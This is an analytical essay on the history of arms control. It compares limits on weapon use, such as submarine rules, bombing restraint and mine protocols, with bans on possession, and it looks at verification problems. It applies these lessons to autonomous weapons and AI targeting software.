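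In November 1914 Britain declared the whole North Sea a military area and in effect blockaded Germany. Germany responded in February 1915 by declaring a "war zone" around the British Isles in which it would sink merchant ships without warning. The United States proposed that both sides use submarines against merchant ships only to stop and search them. Germany agreed, but Britain refused, arguing in part that submarines could not follow the traditional rules anyway. In May a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,000 passengers, 128 of them American. After American protests, Germany ordered its captains in August to spare passenger ships, and attacks on merchant ships declined for the rest of the year. In January 1916 the United States proposed that Germany restrain its submarines in exchange for Britain disarming its merchant ships, but the proposal failed. A year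 later, hoping to break the stalemate, Germany declared unrestricted submarine warfare, and in April 1917 the United States entered the war.

Fear of America seems to have restrained Germany more than reciprocity did. The British surface fleet had already stopped most German sea trade, so few German merchant ships were left for British submarines to spare. Germany gave up a great deal by complying and got little in return from Britain.

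At the Washington conference of 1921–22, Britain proposed abolishing submarines. France and others answered that the problem was how navies had used them, and the conference agreed to limit their use instead. Under the resulting treaty, which is in the ICRC's legal database, a submarine that cannot follow the rules for capturing a merchant ship must leave the ship alone.

That treaty never took effect, but the London Naval Treaty of 1930 included a similar rule with no expiry date. Governments restated the rule in a separate protocol when the rest of the treaty lapsed, as lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* (1936) explains. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the weather was good enough and land or another ship was close by. Forty-eight states, including Germany, had accepted the rule by July 1938, according to Hansard (1938), the record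 of the British Parliament.

On the day Britain declared war in 1939, Hitler ordered German ships to follow the law. Britain again armed its merchant ships and told them to report the position of any submarine they saw, which made them part of the navy's warning system. On 1 October it announced that it had ordered them to ram submarines if they could. In its judgment on Karl Dönitz, who had commanded the German submarines, the Nuremberg tribunal later described how German restraint ended. The judgment, reproduced on the history website PHDN, is the source for every order in this table except Hitler's first.

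| Date | German order |
|---|---|
| 3 September 1939 | Follow the law on merchant ships |
| 21 September | Attack any ship sailing without lights at night in the English Channel |
| 17 October | Attack all enemy merchant ships without warning |
| 1 January 1940 | Attack Greek merchant ships in a zone around the British Isles, and ships of any nationality in part of the Bristol Channel |
| 6 January | Attack any ship in a defined area of the North Sea |
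| 18 January | Sink ships without warning near enemy coasts, wherever Germany could pretend that a mine was responsible (American, Italian, Japanese and Soviet ships excepted) |

The early steps responded to what British ships were actually doing. By January Germany was sinking neutral ships, and it chose places where it could deny responsibility.

The tribunal declined to convict Dönitz over attacks on armed British merchant ships, but it found that he had broken the 1936 protocol by sinking neutral ships in the zones and by ordering his captains not to rescue crews. The defence argued that a submarine's own safety came first and that aircraft had made rescue impossible. The judges replied that a captain who could not rescue the crew had to let the ship go (judgment, second PHDN page). They did not count these breaches in his sentence, because the Allies had fought in much the same way.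 Britain had announced in May 1940 that it would sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the US Pacific Fleet, confirmed that American submarines had waged unrestricted warfare on Japan from the first day.

Harbin, a US Navy lawyer, adds in *Sinking the "Fellowship of the Sea"* that Nimitz said American submarines did not generally rescue enemy survivors if doing so meant undue danger or interfered with the mission. Harbin takes the episode as proof that the rule was impractical, and thinks that keeping unrealistic rules undermines the law. The judges were right, though, that a captain could always obey by not attacking. In practice the rule banned the submarine's most valuable use, and governments had accepted it without admitting this to themselves. An open agreement to attack only warships, which Scharre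 and Lamberth mention as a possibility, would at least have forced governments to decide whether they would give up that use.

### The bombing of cities in 1940

Restraint in bombing lasted about a year, according to Legro's *Cooperation under Fire*, whereas the limits on submarines broke down soon after fighting began. It was hard even to describe which bombing was allowed. In 1923 negotiators drafted rules that let aircraft bomb only military targets, and not even those if they could not be hit without bombing civilians indiscriminately. Near the front, however, aircraft could bomb a town if the troops there were important enough to justify the danger to civilians. Governments never formally adopted these rules.

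When war broke out, President Roosevelt asked the countries involved not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities. Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany still bombed Poland heavily, justifying this by saying Warsaw had defences. Poland managed only one air raid on Germany in return, against a factory.

Germany was much more careful with Britain, which could hit back. Hitler initially forbade air attacks even on British naval forces unless Britain attacked first. Britain bombed German ships but avoided targets on land because of the risk to civilians.

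That changed in May 1940. Scharre and Lamberth attribute it to the German raid on Rotterdam, which killed about 1,000 people, although Allied newspapers reported 30,000 dead. But the British campaign began on the night of 11 May, when bombers raided Mönchengladbach, according to Oxford University Press's blog. The Germans bombed Rotterdam on 14 May, so news of the raid may have helped to widen the campaign but can't have started it.

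British crews still had orders to attack only military targets, such as oil plants and railways. According to *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili*, a conference volume on war and civilians, crews who could not find their targets brought their bombs home. The bombs they did drop fell so inaccurately that the result, according to Scharre and Lamberth, was indiscriminate bombing of cities. The British government could believe it was observing the limit, but people in western Germany had no reason to think so after weeks of nights in shelters, and by early September they were demanding reprisals.

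German orders drew the same distinction. Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, told his crews to avoid unnecessary loss of civilian life, and Hitler reserved for himself any decision to bomb civilians in reprisal. Sarkar recounts in *Saturday, 7 September 1940* that on the night of 24 August, German bombers on their way to Rochester and Thameshaven hit central London by mistake. Hitler had forbidden attacks on the capital without his permission. British aircraft bombed Berlin the next night. Hitler then ordered an all-out attack on London and other major cities, according to the RAF Museum's *The Battle of Britain Phase Four*, and the mass raids began on 7 September. That month British crews received new instructions to drop their bombs wherever they could if they could not find the target.

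Scharre and Lamberth conclude that accident, miscalculation and anger led both governments to escalate, rather than a sudden decision by either that it would gain from doing so. This is only partly convincing. OUPblog notes that bombs had been falling in and around London since mid-August, and that the German command had already ordered raids on the capital to prepare for an invasion. Calling the first big raid "vengeance" was a convenient way to satisfy the German public. The RAF Museum quotes Göring telling his commanders on 3 September that Britain was down to its last hundred fighters and that London had to be the next target. So the stray bombs of August probably gave Germany an excuse as much as a motive. A rule that allows such an excuse still has a serious defect, because a government tempted to escalate will find one more easily when the rule's limits are unclear.

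The economist Thomas Schelling argued that "no gas" held when limits on bombing did not because enemies who can barely communicate need a limit that both would pick out without discussion. He thought the best limits were "qualitative and not a matter of degree". "Some gas" raises questions about how much, where and against whom, and bombing raised the same questions. Britain went from bombing ships to bombing oil plants and rail yards, and then whole cities, with no obvious place to stop. A study from RAND, an American research organisation, also treats the escalation as gradual, but its author warns that relying on a single war biases the lessons. A war in which governments had resisted pressure to escalate might have shown what holds them back.

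### Landmines and incendiary weapons

Protocol II of the CCW, agreed in 1980, tried to protect civilians from mines while still letting armies use them. An army could lay mines near a town only if an enemy military objective was close by, or if it marked the minefield with signs or fences. Mines dropped from aircraft or fired by artillery are hard to fence off, so the army had to record their location accurately or use mines that would deactivate themselves after a time.

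Many countries ignored the rules on marking, and some laid mines deliberately to hurt civilians. Scharre and Lamberth report that by the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries, and that mines had killed thousands of civilians and injured tens of thousands. These figures show how little protection the Protocol gave, though they don't measure breaches of it, because the total almost certainly includes mines from earlier wars and from armies that never joined.

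Marking a minefield makes it less useful to an army, because a fence that warns farmers also warns enemy patrols. A mine may also kill someone ten years after the war, when the army that laid it has gone home and no enemy is left to retaliate.

At the CCW's first conference on mines, in 1995, only 14 countries supported a complete ban. The CCW works by consensus, and the amended protocol that members adopted the next year still permitted antipersonnel mines. The campaigners and governments who wanted a complete ban produced the Mine Ban Treaty outside the CCW.

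Protocol III has a more mixed record. It bans dropping incendiary weapons on military targets inside towns, but an army may fire them from the ground if the target is clearly separated from civilians and the army takes all feasible precautions. Scharre and Lamberth call the rules on both mines and incendiaries "a miserable failure" in their text, but their summary table lists the incendiary rules as a mixed success. The table seems fairer. Syrian and Russian forces did use incendiaries on civilians in Syria, and Israel used white phosphorus in populated parts of Gaza in 2008 and 2009, but of the three only Russia had joined the Protocol. White phosphorus also falls outside the Protocol's definition of an incendiary weapon because armies use it mainly to make smoke, even though it burns people just as badly.

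Some of these defects are easier to repair than others. More accurate weapons, which militaries now have, would have helped the bomber crews of 1940. Redrafting Protocol III could bring white phosphorus under it. A rule that endangers whoever obeys it is much harder to fix, because the other side has to give something up too. Britain, for example, would have had to disarm its merchant ships, which it did not want to do.

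### Rules of conduct in peacetime

Rules on conduct seem to work better between rivals who are not at war. During the Cold War, American and Soviet warships followed each other closely and sometimes collided. In 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia* (Kühn and Williams, 2024) describes it as a set of safety rules that helped commanders stand down or avoid a clash.

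The agreement requires ships to stay far enough apart to avoid a collision, without fixing a distance. Crews may not simulate an attack by pointing guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, and they may not shine searchlights at a ship's bridge. Each side gives several days' notice of activities at sea that could endanger others, and officers from both navies meet every year to review what went wrong. The agreement doesn't limit how many ships either side may have or what they may carry.

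In 2022 the United States announced that it would no longer destroy satellites in tests of ground-launched missiles, and invited other countries to make the same commitment. Such tests can leave thousands of pieces of debris in orbit for years. The commitment restricts how the missiles are tested but does not ban them, so the United States can still test one by firing it at an empty point in space. In December of that year, 155 countries voted for a UN resolution calling for the same restraint, while Russia and China voted against it.

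Russia and China have proposed a treaty that would ban placing weapons in outer space. Christopher Ford, then a US assistant secretary of state, dismissed it as unverifiable and a diplomatic dead end. Ford (2019) argued in *Rules, Norms, and Community* that most space technology has both civilian and military uses, and that the treaty's real aim was to constrain American missile defence. Russia and China could fairly answer that the United States gave up destructive tests only after showing that it could destroy a satellite, and that its moratorium doesn't restrict the missile defences that worry them.

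Ford has a point about verification. When a missile breaks up a satellite, several countries can see the debris on their radars. If a satellite can approach and grab others, an observer would need to know what its owner intends before calling it a weapon. The moratorium is easier to check, but it also covers much less. It protects everyone's satellites from debris in peacetime but would not stop anyone from shooting them down in a war.

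Ford makes a similar case for cyberspace, where the weapons are often software that anyone can copy and hide. A treaty listing forbidden tools would be out of date before governments signed it. In 2015 a UN group of government experts instead recommended that states not damage each other's critical infrastructure or harm the teams that respond to computer emergencies. Because these recommendations concern effects, they still apply when the tools change. They are voluntary, though, and Ford relies on like-minded states to impose consequences on those that ignore them.

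Kühn and Williams want to make this approach the basis for dealings between the United States and China. They consider classical nuclear arms control dead, since the agreements between Washington and Moscow have mostly collapsed and China was never part of them. What they call "behavioral arms control" consists of informal initiatives that reduce military risk by addressing actions that could lead to escalation, rather than capabilities. It has three pillars:

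- *Informality* means joint or unilateral declarations in place of treaties, which also avoids the partisan fights that treaties cause in the US Congress.
- *Responsibility* means refraining from conduct that is generally seen as destabilising, such as some exercises and deployments.
- *Multidimensionality* means covering non-nuclear technologies, including AI, and bringing in more countries, especially from East Asia and the Global South.

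Among other things, they suggest that both countries discourage cyberattacks on nuclear command systems and attacks on early-warning satellites early in a crisis, and that neither country let AI make certain nuclear decisions without human oversight. Some of their ideas would limit capabilities without a treaty. They propose limiting the production of material for warheads, and their example of informal action is the parallel cuts that Washington and Moscow made to their tactical nuclear weapons at the end of the Cold War.

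Kühn and Williams acknowledge that the main difficulty is who decides which behaviour is responsible, and whose interests that decision serves. The United States and its allies led most of the recent initiatives, including a 2023 declaration on military AI that almost 50 states had endorsed by the end of that year. Kühn and Williams cite research suggesting that powerful states like informal arrangements because these constrain them less. China may therefore see "responsible behaviour" as a name for American preferences. Kühn and Williams respond that the United States needs the support of countries like India, South Africa and Brazil, which gives those countries a way to influence the rules. This depends on an American government that cares what those countries think. In April 2024, Kühn and Williams warned that Donald Trump's re-election could fundamentally alter American policy, and he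 was re-elected that November.

Such rules may last better in peacetime. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that complicated rules are more workable then because war adds to the pressure to break them. A captain who keeps a safe distance in peacetime gives up a closer look at the other ship, while one who surfaced to warn a merchant ship in 1939 could lose the submarine and everyone in it. Neither navy wants a collision in peacetime, whereas in war the attacker wants to sink the cargo ship. Governments at peace also have time to ask questions. Britain retaliated for the bombs on London within a day, but two navies at peace can wait until their next meeting to argue about a scraped hull. In terms of the reciprocity model, cheating gains little in peacetime and both sides expect to go on dealing with each other.

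Even in peacetime, limits on conduct don't work when one side wants the danger. The 1972 agreement didn't prevent Soviet ships from deliberately bumping two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988, when the Americans were asserting a right of passage that Moscow rejected. China has shown little interest in a similar agreement for East Asia. It says that preventing crises should come before managing them, which Kühn and Williams read as a complaint about American naval missions near its coast. Rules for passing safely are less attractive to a government that wants a foreign navy to leave than to the country that intends to keep sending it.

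### What similar rules for autonomous systems would require

Uncrewed ships are the closest match to the 1972 agreement. A rule could set a minimum distance between an uncrewed ship and any foreign warship, forbid it to cut across another ship's bow, and require it to answer standard signals, through an operator on shore if necessary. The 1972 agreement left the distance to captains' judgement, but software needs a number, or at least a formula based on speed and size. A fixed rule also helps verification, because a nearby ship can measure the distance by radar without knowing anything about the code.

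A rival can also exploit a fixed distance. If an uncrewed ship always gives way at 500 metres, a rival can herd it out of an area by steering towards it, so the rule would have to bind the approaching ship as well. Ramming an uncrewed ship kills nobody, which makes an accident less likely to escalate but deliberate contact more tempting. In 2016 a Chinese navy crew seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea, near the ship operating it, and China returned it within days. China would probably not treat a crewed vessel so casually.

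The ban on pointing guns is meant to stop one crew from thinking that another is about to fire. It has no good equivalent for autonomous weapons. The matching rule would be to keep the automatic firing mode off near foreign ships in peacetime, but the other crew could not see whether it was off.

In war, the likely limits concern area, duration and type of target. Two armies might agree, for example, that a loitering munition may search only a few square kilometres that an officer has checked for civilians, for no more than 30 minutes, and only for radars and armoured vehicles. The time limit would probably be the easiest to accept. Like the self-deactivation that Protocol II required of some scattered mines, it places little burden on the user, since a small drone soon runs out of power anyway.

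The limit on area is less reliable. A munition that loses satellite navigation to jamming may drift out of its permitted area, much as the German bombers drifted over London. Engineers could make it shut down whenever it loses its position, but then an enemy could use a jammer to disable every munition with this safeguard, while munitions without it kept flying. An army that obeyed the rule would be at a disadvantage, like the submarine captain who surfaced to obey his. Navigation that doesn't depend on satellites, for example by matching camera images to a map, would reduce the problem.

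Limits on target type could run into the merchant ship problem. An enemy who learns that the munitions ignore civilian trucks and fishing boats has a reason to move ammunition in the trucks and give the boats' crews radios to report on warships. International humanitarian law already lets an army attack a truck carrying ammunition, but a sensor may not detect the cargo. Armies would then press to add trucks to the list of permitted targets, which would endanger drivers carrying food. To prevent this, the agreement would also have to forbid each side to use civilian vehicles as cover, which is roughly the trade that Britain turned down in 1916.

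Limits on time and area are also matters of degree, in Schelling's sense, unlike a promise not to target people. A software update can extend a 30-minute limit to an hour, and an enemy examining the wreckage would have trouble telling the difference.

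## Bans on possession and development

An army that does not have a weapon can't use it, however badly the war is going, whereas submarine captains and bomber crews had the means to break their rules on every mission. Complying with a capability limit is mostly up to ministers, generals and factory managers, and they do it in peacetime, when a rival can ask questions and wait for the answers. Accidents also matter less, because building a stockpile of a weapon such as nerve gas takes deliberate effort.

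This protection ends if the state acquires the weapon after all, so its value depends on how much warning rivals get of a breakout.

### The race between building and detecting

Rivals can respond to a breakout by building the same weapon, improving their defences or putting pressure on the cheating state. If they succeed before that state has enough of the weapon to matter, it gains no advantage from cheating. Otherwise, it alone has the weapon until they catch up.

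This table uses invented numbers to show how much the speed of production matters.

| Banned weapon | Time to produce | Time to detect | Time to respond | Time the cheat has an advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles, from a new factory | 24 months | 6 months | 12 months | None |
| Missiles, from a factory kept ready | 9 months | 6 months | 12 months | 9 months |
| Targeting software, when rivals have none | 6 hours | 6 months | 3 months | About 9 months |
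| Targeting software, when rivals have a copy ready | 6 hours | 6 months | 6 hours | About 6 months |

A state that breaks a ban can gain as long an advantage from a factory kept ready as from software, so some treaties on hardware require members to destroy production plants as well as weapons. Destroying a plant delays any later breakout by months, but deleting a program causes no delay if someone has kept a copy. Writing and testing targeting software may take years, but a state can do much of that work lawfully, for drones that wait for an operator's approval, and then copy the result in hours.

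Rivals that keep their own software ready can respond just as quickly. Both sides are then always a few hours from having the banned weapon, and the ban restricts little more than which software they have loaded.

### What inspectors learn by looking

States could shorten the time to detection by letting inspectors in, but they rarely agree to do so. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, blame the other things that inspectors see. In their model, one state promises not to arm, and its rival monitors it and rewards it with a better settlement of their disputes. In each period the promising state can work on the weapon in secret. Let a be the chance that one period's work succeeds, and m the chance that the rival detects the work if it hasn't yet succeeded. G is what the cheat gains from being armed rather than being punished, and S is the largest reward the rival could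 offer for compliance. If secret work costs almost nothing, a deal can hold when:

a + m(1 − a) ≥ aG / S

The left side is the chance that the cheating is revealed in that period, either because the weapon appears or because the rival detects the work. Suppose G is three times S. If the state has a 2% chance of success each month, the rival needs about a 4% chance of detecting the work each month. If the chance of success is 10%, the rival needs about a 22% chance of detection. For a weapon that takes only hours to produce, the rival would need similar chances of detection every hour.

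The model also implies that fear of cheating alone can't explain why arms control is so rare. If inspections revealed only whether a state was arming, some deal would always be possible, even over a weapon that one side could build quickly and the other could counter only slowly. Without a deal, the first state would arm anyway, and its rival would respond just as slowly. With good enough monitoring, a deal would leave neither side worse off than that and save both the expense. (Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that similar results hold when both sides can arm.)

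Inspectors also learn where a base is weak, how many other weapons it holds, or where a ruler sleeps. A deal needs enough transparency to reassure the monitoring state, but not so much that it would do better by attacking or by building up its own forces. Sometimes one side needs to see more than the other can safely reveal, and then no deal is possible.

Between 1991 and 2003, Iraq had reason to fear that weapons inspections would endanger Saddam Hussein. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It could have shown that they were suspended by opening every site. But the United States was trying to get Saddam overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The office that hid the weapons programmes also ran Saddam's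 personal security. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them, but a visit would also show how he was protected. Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at sites like these, and American officials took this as evidence that it had weapons to hide.

Coe and Vaynman think the Iraq War would not have happened if inspections had posed no danger to Saddam, but a government already trying to remove him might have kept trying even if inspectors had found no banned weapons.

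Their evidence from the 1920s and 1930s is more convincing, because the same governments limited one kind of weapon and failed to limit others. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 capped large warships without any inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would hear of one. Limits on aircraft and armies would have needed inspections, since a factory making airliners could switch to bombers. Inspection was feasible, as Allied inspectors had managed to check such limits in defeated Germany. Britain refused to be inspected because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. It had guaranteed France against German attack, and ministers feared that inspectors would expose what one of them called the "bareness of the cupboard". American officials worried that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

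An international inspectorate that reported only whether a state was complying would avoid the problem in principle, but states would have to trust it not to leak what it learned, and Iraq had good reason not to. Negotiators can also exempt the most sensitive sites from inspection. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no monitoring of military bases, including those where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives of the kind a nuclear bomb needs. Coe and Vaynman defend this gap, arguing that a deal with perfect transparency might have been too dangerous for Iran to accept.

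### Telling military and civilian technology apart

Some technologies make this trade-off much worse than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe attribute the difference to two properties. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. It depends on the technology's physical form, how states develop it, where they deploy it, and how fast they can convert civilian versions into weapons. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it tends to grow as the technology gets cheaper. Inspectors have to look harder when the uses are difficult to tell apart, and they see more secrets in the process if the technology is widely used.

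| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of verification | Warships, aircraft and artillery: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: an agreement with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006 and space technology since 1970: no agreements |

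Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone".

Nuclear technology shows why weapons can be controlled even when they are hard to distinguish from civilian technology. An enrichment plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, and only someone inside can tell which. But nuclear plants are separate from a country's conventional forces, so an inspector learns little about its tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspections to steal commercial secrets from their nuclear industry. They accepted inspections partly because these would show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

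Long-range missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets between the mid-1960s and the early 1970s. When the United States proposed a freeze on missiles in 1964, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its space programme and its nuclear forces. The Americans asked for inspections, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch pads. The two governments then agreed to limit missiles without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit spy satellites for the agreement, but Vaynman and Volpe think the change in the rockets mattered more for telling missiles from space launchers. Both changes were probably necessary, since silos helped identify missiles only if the other side could see them.

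Anti-satellite weapons became harder to distinguish from civilian spacecraft in the 1970s, once spacecraft could dock with satellites to repair or sabotage them. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle, which the United States regarded as civilian. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that the necessary inspections might expose sensitive information. Talks failed three times between 1978 and 1989.

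Vaynman and Volpe applied their scheme to 24 technologies, which gave them 29 cases because some technologies changed category over time. They scored the cases themselves, judging that 23 strongly support their theory, one moderately supports it and five are neutral. Some of the cases they count as strong support are weak evidence. Motor vehicles, for example, are counted because no agreement limits them, but the dataset records no attempt to negotiate one.

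Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone. The signs of military use would be deep in the source code, and states would hesitate to reveal that code because their other weapons and commercial products use the same techniques. This is a forecast, since their dataset leaves out technologies that only improve other weapons. The dataset does include drones, and military drones were easy to tell from civilian ones until about 2006, when cheap civilian models spread. For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting behaviour instead of capabilities. Outsiders can observe the effects of an action without seeing the code, but they can respond only after the damage is done.

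### Germs, chemicals and missiles

The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement that Vaynman and Volpe found in the dead zone, and it has no inspectors. It bans germs and toxins by purpose, so a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The convention does not expressly ban use, which the Geneva Protocol already covered, but members have since agreed that any use would breach the convention. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto.

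The Soviet Union, which could veto any Security Council investigation into violations, joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its germ weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed tainted meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Governments later spent six years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would endanger trade secrets and its own defensive research without reliably detecting violations.

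The Chemical Weapons Convention has far stronger checks. Members declare their weapons and relevant factories, destroy the weapons under supervision, and admit inspectors from a permanent organisation in The Hague. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this partly to armed forces having kept chemical weapons isolated in specialised units. The civilian chemical industry is widespread, however, and companies pressed for rules to protect their secrets. A member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, but the host may cover equipment and log off computers, and can keep inspectors outside the site for up to 108 hours. A state would struggle to clean up a nerve gas plant in that time, but could easily delete a program.

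The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile of chemical weapons in 2023. Undeclared weapons are harder to eliminate. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but international investigators concluded that its forces used sarin in 2017, so it had either hidden some or made more.

The negotiators of the INF Treaty made compliance easier to verify by widening the ban. The same missile could carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and neither side wanted the other to examine its warheads. They therefore banned all ground-launched missiles within the treaty's range limits, whatever warhead they carried, so that inspectors only had to identify the missile.

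Even so, Coe and Vaynman describe how inspections nearly prevented a deal. These missiles travelled on mobile launchers that satellites could miss, so the United States first proposed inspections at any time and place. The Soviets refused, and American officials eventually realised they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would see stealth technology and industrial processes. The final arrangement gave inspectors much narrower access. At a missile factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

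Domestic politics may have mattered as much as the sensor. Vaynman argues in a later book that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can lead rivals who expect deception to take a calculated risk on intensive verification. After Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, the Soviet leadership decided that its generals were exaggerating the danger of inspections.

The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991, and inspections ended in 2001 as planned. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile with a banned range. Russia denied it and later said the missile could fly only 480 kilometres, just under the banned range. By then no inspectors were available to settle the dispute, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

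### Mines and cluster munitions

The treaties on mines and cluster munitions rely mainly on members' own reports and on monitoring by campaigners. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear mined land, according to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025). UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office, lists Greece and Ukraine as having missed the deadline for destroying their stocks.

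The cluster munitions treaty has a better compliance record. Mines Action Canada (2026) reports that 42 members have destroyed 1.49 million cluster munitions containing 179 million bomblets, and that no member has been confirmed to have used, made or transferred any since joining. Members may keep a few cluster munitions for training and research, in addition to the weapons that the treaty's definition exempts. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026) counts six members that still do, of which Germany keeps the most, with 50 munitions. Only about half of all members regularly file their yearly reports.

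This good record is partly due to which countries joined. All 18 countries that still make cluster munitions, or reserve the right to, are outside the treaty. Russia and Ukraine, which have both used them in their war, have not joined either. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people worldwide in 2025, 927 of them in Ukraine.

### Leaving before a war

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led several of Russia's neighbours to reconsider both treaties. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty first. Its president's office argued that the treaty limited the country's defences and weakened deterrence, according to Via Baltica's *Lithuania*. The ICRC said that no state had previously renounced a global humanitarian treaty.

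In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty too, citing the growing threat to NATO members that border Russia and Belarus (Liang, 2025, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*). Finland gave a similar reason for withdrawing, the worsening security environment (Ukrinform, 2026, *Finland officially withdraws from Ottawa landmine treaty*). Both treaties require six months' notice of withdrawal.

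| State | Treaty | Notice given | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | Mines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Mines | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Mines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Human Rights Watch objects in *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) that the withdrawals put civilians at long-term risk. The treaty's remaining members expressed regret, but New Zealand and four Latin American countries considered that response too weak. According to Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026), Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start making mines.

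These withdrawals have much the same cause as the collapse of a use limit in wartime: a government decides that restraint does it more harm than good. Russia never joined either treaty, so its neighbours were getting no Russian restraint in return for their own. A government has to abandon a possession ban earlier than a use limit, because an army without mines must first buy or make them, train with them and plan where to lay them. A navy that already owns submarines can wait until war comes and then change its orders.

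The Mine Ban Treaty adds a legal reason for countries that fear invasion to leave early, because a state at war cannot withdraw. The rule was meant to keep members from leaving when the ban mattered most. Ukraine was already at war, so it could not withdraw. It received American antipersonnel mines in late 2024, and Landmine Monitor (2025) found growing signs that it was using mines. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty, but the other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension.

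A rule fails less dangerously when states withdraw from it before a war than when they break it during one. Germany changed its submarine orders from full compliance to sinking neutral ships in about four months, partly in secret. The five neighbours of Russia that left the mine ban announced their plans, held votes in parliament and gave notice, so nobody had to guess whether an incident was deliberate. They also remain bound by the older law on distinguishing civilians from fighters. However, they may lay mines for a war that never comes.

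The notice period also slows a breakout, since a state that leaves lawfully has to wait six months before it can begin production. A state that wanted to produce mines would also need time to set up a factory, but for targeting software the notice period would be almost all the warning that rivals got. A state that was willing to cheat would not give notice at all.

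## How past agreements fared, sorted by design

The agreements described so far are mostly famous ones, and a few famous cases can support almost any lesson. Scharre and Lamberth end their survey with a list of 44 attempts at arms control, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 cluster munitions treaty. For each, they record the type of rule and whether it worked, meaning whether it restrained what states did. Sorting the list by type gives a rough comparison of the two designs.

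### The count

In this table, "held" covers outcomes that Scharre and Lamberth describe as wholly, largely or generally successful. The next column covers rules that worked only partly or only for a time.

| Type of rule | Entries | Held | Held partly or for a time | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on use | 13 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Restriction on some uses | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Ban on production or possession | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
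| Cap on numbers | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Limit on deployment | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Limit on spread to other countries | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The table leaves out six entries: three ancient rules whose outcome nobody knows, Henry VIII's limits on who could own guns, the treaties on nuclear testing, and a submarine ban that governments never ratified.

The nine use bans that held cover poison (two entries), gas, exploding bullets, expanding bullets, undetectable fragments, blinding lasers, altering the environment as a weapon, and weapons that cause needless injury. Counting two of these as having held is generous. Scharre and Lamberth call the record on needless injury "mixed, but generally successful", and say technology superseded the rule on exploding bullets, though states kept to its spirit.

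One of the eight bans on production or possession was unwritten. In the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-edged bayonet after reports that British and French troops would torture and kill soldiers they found with it. Of the eight, only the INF Treaty lasted for a time and then ended.

One entry, a 1907 Hague rule, seems to be in the wrong row. Scharre and Lamberth code it as a ban on use, but it was a conditional limit on use, because it forbade bombing undefended towns and allowed bombing defended ones. Moving it leaves 12 complete bans on use, nine of which held, and four conditional limits, none of which clearly held.

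To test whether luck could explain the gap, suppose the nine successes were distributed at random among these 16 entries. The chance that none would fall on the original three conditional limits is 7/16 × 6/15 × 5/14, or about 6%. With four conditional limits, it is about 2%. The Geneva Protocol could also be counted as a conditional limit, because many of its members reserved the right to answer gas with gas. Then eight of 11 complete bans held, as did one of five conditional limits, and luck would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time. The count therefore favours complete bans, but how strongly depends on how one or two treaties are classified.

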